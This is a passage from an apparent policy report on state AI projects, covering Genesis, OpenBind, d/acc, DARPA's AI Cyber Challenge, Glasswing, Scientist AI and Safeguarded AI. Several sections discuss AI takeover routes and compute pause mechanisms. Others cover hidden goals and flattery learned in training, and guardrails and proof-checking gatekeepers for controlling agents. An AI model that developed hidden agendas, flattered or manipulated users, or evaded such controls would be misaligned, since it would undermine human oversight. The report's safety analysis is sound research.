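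The other interpretation is that officials used the race to get support for science they already wanted to do. Two months after the hearing, Gil told staff at Brookhaven that "we're doing this not because we're AI lovers", and that the purpose was better science. He would naturally emphasise rivals to Congress and discovery to physicists. The Biden administration had also proposed an AI programme for the national laboratories, FASST, which IFP says never got beyond planning. Genesis has reached nearly 300 projects, most of which would fit in an ordinary science budget.

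The second interpretation fits the selected projects better, while the first better describes what the government now says the mission is for. If the race language was a way to raise money, it has worked better on federal agencies and companies than on Congress, which refused the largest request for new funds. But foreign governments are more likely to read the slogan about winning than the grant descriptions, and the slogan gives them a reason to treat even the harmless projects as part of a contest. Allies seem less concerned. The Department of Energy has announced a $1 billion partnership with Japan, the mission's first international partner.

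### Choosing fewer challenges

IFP supports Genesis but thinks it has too many goals. In advice written shortly before the July 2026 awards, it compared Genesis's 26 goals with the Manhattan Project's one. It recommended that the department decide whether to prioritise the challenges or a platform for all scientists, because they need different things. A project on nuclear waste needs data and experts from a few specific laboratories, whereas a general platform has to connect equipment across the department.

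If officials choose the challenges, IFP wants them to select a handful and set a numerical target for each, such as how much to reduce the cost of nuclear cleanup. The best candidates would be those where government has an advantage over companies, such as basic science, classified research and coordination of the electricity grid. If officials choose the platform, they should concentrate on what others will not supply. The national laboratories are clearly strong at producing scientific data, but companies already lead in scientific AI models and are investing heavily in automated laboratories. A new government model would therefore need a particular justification, such as open weights or access to specialised knowledge. IFP also wants the department to keep funding basic research outside Genesis, because some fields lack the data for AI to help.

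IFP acknowledges that a shorter list would be politically difficult, because each laboratory has the support of a state and members of Congress, and those that lost a challenge might turn against the programme. It proposes letting every laboratory compete for the chosen subjects and leaving existing grants alone. Later that month the White House instead expanded the list, announcing new challenges in health, transport and space. By late 2026 the mission had 33 challenges, according to the article on the Futurist Awards. In November Gil and the laboratory directors again declined to define success by a single outcome.

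The department could start many small projects, as it has done, and still promise Congress only five or six results. A longer list has the advantage of allowing for uncertainty, since AI may work very well in some fields and fail in others, and nobody knows in advance which. But the phases already deal with that uncertainty.

### First results

It is too early to judge most of the projects. A nine-month Phase I project that began in July 2026 would finish in April 2027, and the three-year projects will run until about 2029. The figures in Gil's November talk mainly measured the size of the effort: proposals received, projects started and computing donated.

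Work that started sooner has produced more concrete early reports. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests variations of computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist there, estimated in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that it had reduced some code optimisation from months or even years to "something like days", though this was not a controlled comparison. The team had to specify carefully what counted as an improvement, and experts still have to test the code before scientists can rely on it. Faster code also helps science only if computing time was limiting the research.

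The largest nuclear project could eventually provide a much stronger result. It aims to halve both the time needed to develop reactors and the cost of operating them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. But reactors take years to license and build, so a three-year grant will probably end before anyone knows whether a complete plant was cheaper. An interim test could measure whether engineers finished a particular design or licence application in half the usual time without making more errors.

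### OpenBind

Britain's OpenBind is a much smaller programme with a simpler purpose. The government announced it in June 2025 with up to £8 million of funding. A consortium that uses Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility in Oxfordshire, will measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The consortium aims to produce 20 times as much of this data as researchers had collected in the previous 50 years, and to make it available for training AI models that help find new drugs.

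OpenBind shows how a government can contribute to AI without trying to build the best model. The Protein Data Bank is a good precedent. This public collection of protein structures began at Brookhaven and later supplied the training data for AlphaFold. Its founders did not need to know which company would eventually use it, or to compete with that company. OpenBind will likewise have succeeded if another country uses its data to build a better drug-discovery model.

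The programme's goal is easy to check because anyone can count the measurements and check their quality. But the staff could reach the required count by studying thousands of similar molecules on a few convenient proteins, so a careful charter would also specify how varied the proteins must be and how accurate the measurements must be. It might also set rules for data that could help someone design a poison, because a limited budget and a finished dataset do not restrict how others use the data.

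Genesis already includes projects like OpenBind, such as the plan to enlarge the RNA database fivefold. The main difference is that OpenBind's whole mission is to produce one dataset. Once the consortium has done so, the British government can decide whether to pay for another, while the Department of Energy will still have to pursue Genesis's broader goal of doubling the productivity of American science.

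## Defensive acceleration and public defence projects

OpenBind will produce data that anyone can use to look for new drugs. Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, want to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and to make them similarly widely available. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Governments already fund some projects that at least partly fit it. The best documented uses AI to find and repair software flaws, though the same tool can serve both defence and attack.

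### What the "d" stands for

Buterin was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto" and to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He shared much of the enthusiasm but thought people should choose which technologies to speed up. He wrote that the "d" in d/acc could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. In a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), he combined all four into "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration".

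He explained the combination by describing what goes wrong when a part is missing. If people decentralise technology without favouring defence, attackers gain power along with everyone else. If they favour defence but give a central authority control of it, that authority may become the main danger. If they try to hold technology back, whoever cheats gets ahead.

Buterin divides defence into four kinds. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defence covers air filters, cheap tests, vaccines and wastewater monitoring. Cyber defence protects computers and the data on them, while information defence helps people recognise scams and false claims. He separates the last two by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They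 can agree when someone steals from a digital wallet, but they often disagree about which political claims are misinformation.

His reasons are political as well as practical. He argues that open and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland's mountains as an example. Where attack is easy, he says, people are more likely to accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

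Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Differential technology development requires only that technologies arrive in the right order, for example a vaccine before the engineered virus it protects against. A secret government laboratory with a monopoly on the vaccine could meet that requirement, but it would be a poor example of d/acc.

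D/acc also differs from ordinary military defence. Buterin wants tools that make people safer whoever is in charge, whereas armies protect their countries partly by threatening to strike back, and a weapon is useful to them because their own side controls it. He doubted that enthusiasm for military technology made sense unless people believed the dominant power would reliably be in the right, both now and in the future.

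He is also wary of civilian governments. He wrote that MAGIC, the proposed consortium with a legal monopoly on advanced AI, would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. In nine informal polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any company, government or international body monopolise it. The results show that his audience strongly shares his concern, though his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

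A state d/acc project therefore departs somewhat from Buterin's idea, but it can still be compatible with it, since he accepts public funding and partly credits government research money for cheap solar power. A government stays closer to his intentions if it funds many independent teams, publishes what they make and lets other people run it.

### Liability and a pause button

Buterin found the objection from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said d/acc might be a good plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but AGI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, society would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered no specific way to do this, and in 2025 he proposed two.

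He prefers legal liability for harm. He would place it mainly on the users of AI, because they decide what the AI does, and also on the companies that develop AI models or offer them as a service, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he suggests that the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks should be liable for what the AI then does. A company whose insecure servers helped an AI attack a power grid could have to pay part of the damage. This would create demand for defensive technology without public spending.

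The stronger proposal is a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only with three weekly signatures, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would authorise every device or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Laptops and other consumer hardware would be unaffected.

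Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so society would have to use the extra time to build defences.

The pause is in tension with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could stop most large-scale AI by withholding its signature. A body could also threaten to do this for unrelated ends, as could the holders of the kill switches in Forethought's plan for an international AGI project. However, the signatories would be less dangerous than a consortium with a monopoly, because they would have no AI of their own to command and could stop other people's work but not direct it.

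### When defence has the advantage

A government that funds d/acc assumes that some technologies favour defenders, that markets underfund them, and that public money can make them arrive sooner. If it also hopes to calm an AI race this way, it must assume that stronger defences reduce what anyone gains by attacking, and so reduce the need to race.

A simple way to check whether a technology favours defence is to imagine that attackers have it too. An air filter doesn't help anyone spread a virus. Software written in a memory-safe language lacks a whole class of flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. But an AI system that searches for flaws helps both sides, and which side benefits more depends on whether defenders repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify and that their role may change over time. He thinks the distinction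 is still usable, just as people use the idea of freedom despite disagreeing about exactly what it covers.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised a more fundamental objection: AI may disfavour both defence and decentralisation. If so, d/acc would be working against the most important technology of the period. This could happen because AI makes it easy to try thousands of attacks, only one of which has to succeed, and because the best systems may belong to whoever owns the most chips.

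Buterin concedes much of the point about decentralisation. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI grows faster than exponentially, a developer that starts slightly ahead will widen its relative lead. He also doubts that a balance among many competing AIs would last. Ethereum's supporters reduced the share of its most popular software from over 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort.

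His essays contain several partial answers. He wants developers to build AI as a tool under close human direction, and eventually to connect it to people through brain-computer interfaces so that humans keep up with the machines. The hardware pause would provide extra time. He also points out that AI helps defenders write better software, and that formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, is improving. A proof can help defenders permanently, because attackers cannot find a flaw that the proof has ruled out.

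These answers are stronger on defence than on decentralisation. Secure code and clean air would still help if attackers had excellent AI, although a proof of secure code shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be flawed. But apart from a pause of a year or two, Buterin proposes little that would stop whoever owns the most compute from getting further ahead. A government could reasonably fund defences that pass the test above while doubting that they will do much to spread power.

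### What markets leave undone

The economic case is that many defences are public goods. Thousands of companies may depend on one free software library, and each would prefer that another paid to secure it. Buterin has found that funding schemes based on public votes can make this worse, because the money goes to well-known applications and not to the obscure components they depend on.

His latest remedy, deep funding, replaces broad questions about a project's value with narrow ones. A juror compares two components and estimates how much more one contributed to a particular product. Competing AI models then try to predict the jurors' answers for a whole network of components, and the scheme relies most on the combination of models that best matches the answers jurors gave. A government could use something similar to decide which libraries to secure, though developers would soon learn to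 make their components look important.

Private funders already pay for some defensive work. IFP reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. The start-up incubator Entrepreneurs First launched a defensive technology programme, inspired by Buterin's essay, that offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses and a possible investment of $250,000. AI companies also have a commercial reason to look for flaws, since impressive discoveries help to sell their models, but they have less reason to pay a volunteer to check a repair. The case for public money is therefore best made separately for each task. IFP takes this approach in its call for project ideas, accepting only those that address a market failure or a gap in policy.

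### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the best evidence that public money can speed up the development of a defensive technology. According to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use large language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java. The organisers planted artificial flaws in the code so they could measure how many each system missed. Scoring in the final favoured quick, accurate repairs.

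DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal results and total prizes of $29.5 million. The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found by chance | 1 | 18 |

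DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so some accounts give lower percentages. The real flaws are more persuasive evidence than the planted ones because nobody designed them for a contest. The teams also produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws.

The contest's most quoted figure is an average cost of $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this average covers every scoring success, including proofs that a flaw existed and assessments of bug reports as well as repairs. The seven finalists spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they repaired. Several teams often worked on the same flaw, so one system working alone would probably cost less. Neither figure includes the prizes or the engineers' time.

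The contest probably did not cause all of the large improvement between the two rounds. Commercial language models also improved during that year, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. DARPA gave the teams a reason to build the systems that surround the model, including ways to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works. These checks may be the most valuable parts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test patches on their unusual equipment, if they can install them at all.

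After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. Infrastructure operators were harder to sign up. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were enough, and some could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success in a partnership with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

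The contest had an unusually well-bounded mission, with a deadline, a fixed prize fund and a test that did not depend on any foreign programme. DARPA also followed Buterin's principles more closely than one might expect of a military agency, by paying independent teams and requiring them to release their systems as open-source software. Attackers can download those systems, but maintainers with no budget can use them too. Trent Brunson, director of research and development at Trail of Bits, warned that a company might spend $50,000 or more searching its code with a commercial model without realising it. He has an interest in promoting the cheaper open-source tools, though the difference in cost is probably real.

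### Giving defenders a head start

To confirm a flaw, a defender usually has to show that someone could trigger it, and that demonstration is close to what an attacker needs. Developers of very capable models have therefore tried to give defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, but withheld it from the public because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Anthropic also lets approved security professionals use its public models without some of the usual restrictions on cyber work.

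Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after a month, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit.

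Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious. They therefore had to correct the model's rating in nearly four in ten cases, which takes skilled work.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75, or about 14%. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes a total of 1,596 flaws of all severities reported in 281 projects, with 97 repaired, or about 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

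Anthropic said it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more repairs soon. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger for 2 November listed 37,966 findings and only 217 repairs. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 repairs.

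Dividing the 217 repairs by the 37,966 findings does not give a repair rate, because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck, a security company, treats the gap as a failure, but its own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of repairs in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The 15 repairs in two months still look poor, even if some are missing.

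Mistaken reports make the backlog worse because volunteers spend time on them that could have gone into repairs. When VulnCheck wrote, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. Results from one project are weak evidence about the others.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the important flaws in time.

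The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he also complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic cites outside evidence for the model's strength, including tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. But if Schneier is right about the other models, the partners had less of a head start than they thought, because attackers could already have used those models to find many of the same flaws.

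### Why repairs take so long

Timings from the contest, Anthropic and hospitals suggest that writing a patch is now one of the quicker steps. For the last two rows, Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* cites an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| AI systems in DARPA's final submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| A serious flaw found by Mythos gets a patch | 2 weeks |
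| Organisations outside health care patch a flaw | 60–90 days |
| Health-care organisations patch a flaw | 491 days |

The rows cover different flaws and measure from different starting points, so they can't be added together. The two-week average may also be too short, because it would leave out unfinished repairs, and maintainers had patched only 75 of about 530 serious flaws when Anthropic published it.

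Companies can fix software flaws faster when they own the code. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched using reports from Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to the companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal process for reporting flaws. A better model would do little to solve that problem, though paying maintainers might help.

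In the long run, flaw-finding AI could favour defenders, because developers will be able to search their code before they release it and an old program contains a finite number of flaws. The danger is greatest in the next few years, while people are still repairing old software. A Cloud Security Alliance memo, quoted in IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026), warned that attackers would gain disproportionately because organisations had not designed their patching for this environment. Even publishing a patch can help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw is in every copy that hasn't been updated.

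A public project could do more good by paying for software repairs than by building another system to find flaws. It could list the software that hospitals and water companies depend on, pay people to check reports and review patches, and promise to repair every confirmed serious flaw in named institutions within 60 days. An auditor could check whether the project kept that promise without assessing what a rival's AI could do. The project would also need to replace some old equipment that nobody can patch, which could easily cost more than the AI.

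Early access also has a political drawback. Under Glasswing, a private company decided whose software to protect first, and large technology companies were among the first to benefit. This defence is much more centralised than Buterin wants, although an immediate public release would have helped attackers while most of the flaws were still unfixed. A government could make the arrangement fairer by publishing the criteria for access and reserving places for small projects that many people depend on.

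### Britain and the IFP proposals

In April 2026, two weeks after Glasswing began, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked leading AI companies to help build a national cyber defence. The UK Government announcement described systems that would find and address weaknesses in critical networks by themselves, faster than any human could. Jarvis called this a "generational endeavour". The announcement included no budget, deadline or test of success, so it was more an invitation to companies than a project.

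The same announcement included £90 million to improve cyber resilience, including in small and medium-sized businesses. The government planned to spend the money over three years through existing schemes and did not set it aside for AI defences. It also invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge to make cyber security a responsibility of the board, join a free early-warning service and require their suppliers to meet a basic security standard.

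These measures may be a better use of the next three years than an autonomous national defence. Anthropic recommends old-fashioned precautions, such as securing default settings and requiring more than a password to log in, because they help even when a patch arrives late. The spending is limited in amount and duration, but the government would also need a target for how many businesses become more secure.

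IFP's defensive proposals are more specific. Its Launch Sequence, a series that began with 16 proposals in 2025, included the plan to translate old code into Rust. IFP reports that the plan's author, Herbie Bradley, has since won grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding the nonprofit. These grants are progress, but they fall far short of the federal funding the plan asked for.

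IFP has since asked for more ideas and listed examples without giving costs or end dates. Several could have a clear end point if a government wrote one into the contract.

| IFP's idea | A possible end point | What would have to continue |
|---|---|---|
| An open design for tamper-proof hardware | A published design that withstands an agreed set of attacks | Revisions as attackers improve |
| Passive disinfection of indoor air | A device that meets a set standard of safety, effectiveness and price | Installation and maintenance |
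| Methods to check which models a data centre runs | A successful trial that keeps the owner's secrets | Inspections, if governments agree to them |
| A clearing house for signs of biological terrorism | None, since it would be a permanent service | Collecting and assessing reports |

Of these, the disinfection device passes the test for defensive technology most easily, because it would protect just as well if an enemy had one. The data-centre checks would help governments verify an agreement to limit AI, so they might do more than any cyber defence to slow a race. The clearing house would be useful to its operator for purposes that have little to do with defence.

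### Biological early warning

Early warning of outbreaks is one of the better candidates for public money in biology. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 where wastewater monitoring detects an outbreak early, people update their pocket air testers to recognise the new virus, and filtered air slows its spread. The Nucleic Acid Observatory is working on part of this. IFP reports that Simon Grimm is scaling up metagenomic sequencing there, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so, unlike a test for a known disease, can detect a virus nobody was looking for.

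An early-warning programme never finishes, because a new disease could always appear, but a government can still set limits on it. A five-year contract might specify the number of monitoring sites, the maximum time from a sample to an alert, and the smallest outbreak the system must detect. Officials could test the system by adding harmless genetic markers to wastewater without telling the staff. If the system missed them, the government could change or end the contract without waiting for a real pandemic.

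Dual use is also a problem in biology, but the risk varies more than in software. IFP warns that tools which speed up the life sciences may also make biological weapons easier to design. Monitoring and clean air carry little of this risk, while some research on vaccines and treatments requires scientists to study or handle dangerous organisms. Buterin mentions the disputed possibility that government-funded research into making viruses more dangerous caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether or not it did, a protective goal doesn't make every method safe, so a charter for biological defence should specify which experiments are forbidden.

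The IFP clearing house carries a different risk because it would create a central store of information about people who had mostly done nothing wrong, which is close to the kind of protection Buterin fears. It would combine weak warning signs, such as suspicious conversations with AI systems and flagged orders for synthetic DNA, and pass the worrying cases to the authorities. This might catch an attacker no single company would have noticed. Cryptography might reduce the risk to privacy by letting companies find matches without revealing everyone's records, and strict rules on deleting data would help.

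### Would stronger defences slow a race?

The argument that defence reduces the need to race depends on how a country ahead in AI would use its advantage. Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people. Cyber, biological and information defences would each make one of these harder. The same defences would protect a country against a rival with better AI, so its leaders would have less reason to fear that the rival's lead would be decisive.

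This seems right but incomplete, because governments also want AI for economic growth, intelligence and conventional weapons. Secure software wouldn't stop a rival from building better drones or taking over a profitable industry. Leaders also could not know whether their defences would hold against a system more capable than any they had tested. A country with strong defences might become more willing to attack, because it would fear retaliation less. Its rivals may also be unable to tell a defensive programme from an offensive one.

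Defensive projects have shown little sign so far of having this calming effect. The United States ran the AI Cyber Challenge and still promises to win a race for "Super Intelligence". This is only weak evidence against the theory, since one contest could hardly have changed national strategy, but nothing in the record of these projects supports the theory either.

Defensive projects can strengthen the case for racing. The teams in DARPA's contest relied on language models from leading American companies, and Glasswing's partners relied on an unreleased one. A government whose hospitals and banks need such models to stay secure has another reason to want its own companies to stay ahead. The government could reduce this incentive by favouring defences that still work when a rival has a better model, such as memory-safe code, formal proofs and clean air.

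## Projects that would build only limited AI systems

Formal proofs can be used to restrict an AI system, as well as to secure ordinary software. Requiring a proof before an AI may act is one way to build limits into the system itself, whatever the project's mission. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme began with this idea. Scientist AI, which Canada and Germany have agreed to fund, would answer questions without having goals of its own. A third proposal, Tool AI, is a rule on which abilities developers may combine in one system.

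### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to it) to become a dangerous agent. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances, since it could only report probabilities. Removing one of the three should be enough to prevent most losses of control, but they restrict both goals and affordances because each is a matter of degree.

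Proponents of limited AI systems worry that current training methods give models goals by accident. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes chatbots' flattery to this second step, because a model trained to please learns to pay attention to the effects of its answers.

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes causal explanations of the data and weights each one in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | explanation), where L is the explanation's length in bits and P(data | explanation) is the probability of the data if the explanation is true. Short explanations that fit the data therefore get the most weight. An explanation that needs ten extra bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Bengio and colleagues think this length penalty would also discourage explanations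 with a hidden agenda, though they want more research on this.

The second part, the inference machine, answers questions. It works out what each explanation implies about the answer, then averages the results using the weights. There are too many explanations to check one by one, so developers would train a neural network to approximate the average, partly on examples simulated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but which takes a large network to play well. Developers can train that network on as many simulated games as they have the computing power to run.

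Scientist AI also has to separate what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company said this, and separately estimate whether the product is safe.

### A worked example

One use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that the guardrail only has to estimate whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm, and reject the action if so.

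Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's network, and the harm to avoid is an outage. For simplicity, suppose only two explanations fit what the system knows about the network. In the first, the fault affects a single program. In the second, the backup system shares the faulty code, so the patch could disable both.

The second explanation takes three more bits to describe, so it starts with an eighth of the first one's weight. But it makes some recent errors in the backup system twice as probable. The ratio of the first to the second is therefore 8 to 2, or 80% and 20%.

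| Explanation | Weight | Risk of an outage if true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault affects one program | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| The backup system shares the fault | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Both together | 100% | | 2.08% |

If the hospital's threshold is 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the likelier explanation would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and approved it. The engineers can also see from the result what to investigate. If inspecting the backup system lowered the weight of the second explanation below about 9%, the average risk would drop below 1% and the patch could go ahead.

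Bengio and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, in which the guardrail would refuse an action if it were dangerous under any sufficiently plausible interpretation of the safety instructions. Under either rule, somebody has to choose the threshold. A hospital and an army would probably choose differently, and there is no mathematical way to determine which choice is right.

### Keeping goals out

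A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail might cause a run on the bank. If training rewarded Scientist AI for long-term accuracy, it could learn to prefer answers that make the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards against this. Developers would train the system on a fixed set of data, so that it could never improve its score by changing anything outside the computer. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that the prediction would ignore any bank run the answer itself might cause. They would have to avoid questions with contradictory assumptions, because any answer would count as correct, and a hidden goal could influence which one the system gave.

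The system could still help with research by suggesting the experiment most likely to distinguish between two competing explanations. Human scientists could then carry it out. For a programme like Genesis, this might provide much of the benefit of an AI scientist without giving an agent control of the laboratory.

### LawZero and its backers

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its most substantial result so far is theoretical. LawZero announced a mathematical safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026), and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets it out in two stages. The first is an argument that the right training would make the system's central component, the Predictor, accurate and honest. The second is a derivation of a bound on the risk that the Predictor causes harm. It relies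 on "consequence-invariance", the condition that training must never reward the Predictor for what its predictions bring about.

The paper states its assumptions and discusses objections, so critics can challenge specific claims. But a safety case for a design doesn't show that anyone can build it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the key methods only on field-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. LawZero was still developing the system in September 2026. The original short-term plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails, which Bengio and colleagues admit would not be perfectly reliable. Such a guardrail would also start from a model trained to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

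Canada and Germany have nevertheless decided to pay for the next stage. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that they would provide up to C$300 million for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million (a little over C$160 million).

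The ministers' reasons went beyond safety. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the design an alternative to potentially uncontrollable agents, but he also said it would strengthen technological sovereignty. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned helping Canadian industries compete. LawZero's stated aim, a fundamentally new form of advanced, safe and capable AI, has no obvious end point. The main limit on the project is therefore the kind of system it may build, and a sponsor who cared more about sovereignty than safety might come to see that limit as negotiable.

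LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Large government grants make it harder to avoid government pressure, although having two sponsors gives LawZero some protection if one changes its mind.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by the programme's first director, starts from a weakness of ordinary safety tests. Testers can try only a finite number of questions, so they may prove a model unsafe but can't give much assurance that it is safe. Users can also connect a model to other software in ways that no tester tried.

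In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Their approach for AI has three parts: a mathematical model of the setting, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the model.

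For a large battery that helps to balance an electricity grid, the process might go as follows.

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a model of how demand, generation and the battery affect one another, including the range of conditions they are unsure about.
2. They write the specification. For example, the chance that the battery pushes the grid outside its safe operating range in any year must be below one in a million.
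3. An AI trains a controller, a neural network that decides when the battery charges, and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, well-tested program checks the proof. If any step is wrong, the program rejects the controller and the AI has to try again.
5. Operators install a controller that passes. They also install a monitor, which compares real readings with the model, and a simpler backup controller in case the two diverge.

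Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state of the system. If every action of the controller lowers this number, the system can never reach the dangerous states, just as a ball that only rolls downhill can never climb out of a bowl. Finding a suitable function for a neural network may be extremely hard, but once an AI has proposed one, a checker can test it far more easily.

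Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". He planned to demonstrate it in at least one narrow field where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds, and suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G phone networks. He also hoped to change the incentives behind the AI race. He thought it would become rational for governments to cooperate if they believed the gatekeeper approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and capture more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. These figures come from a simplified model of how governments would behave, and relying on them would be unwise.

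### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which would have given £18 million to a single nonprofit. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

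ARIA later dropped its planned call for work on physical systems such as energy networks. In an earlier version of its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it said that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Showing companies a safer way to use AI does less good if anyone can get a powerful model without safeguards. ARIA let existing projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

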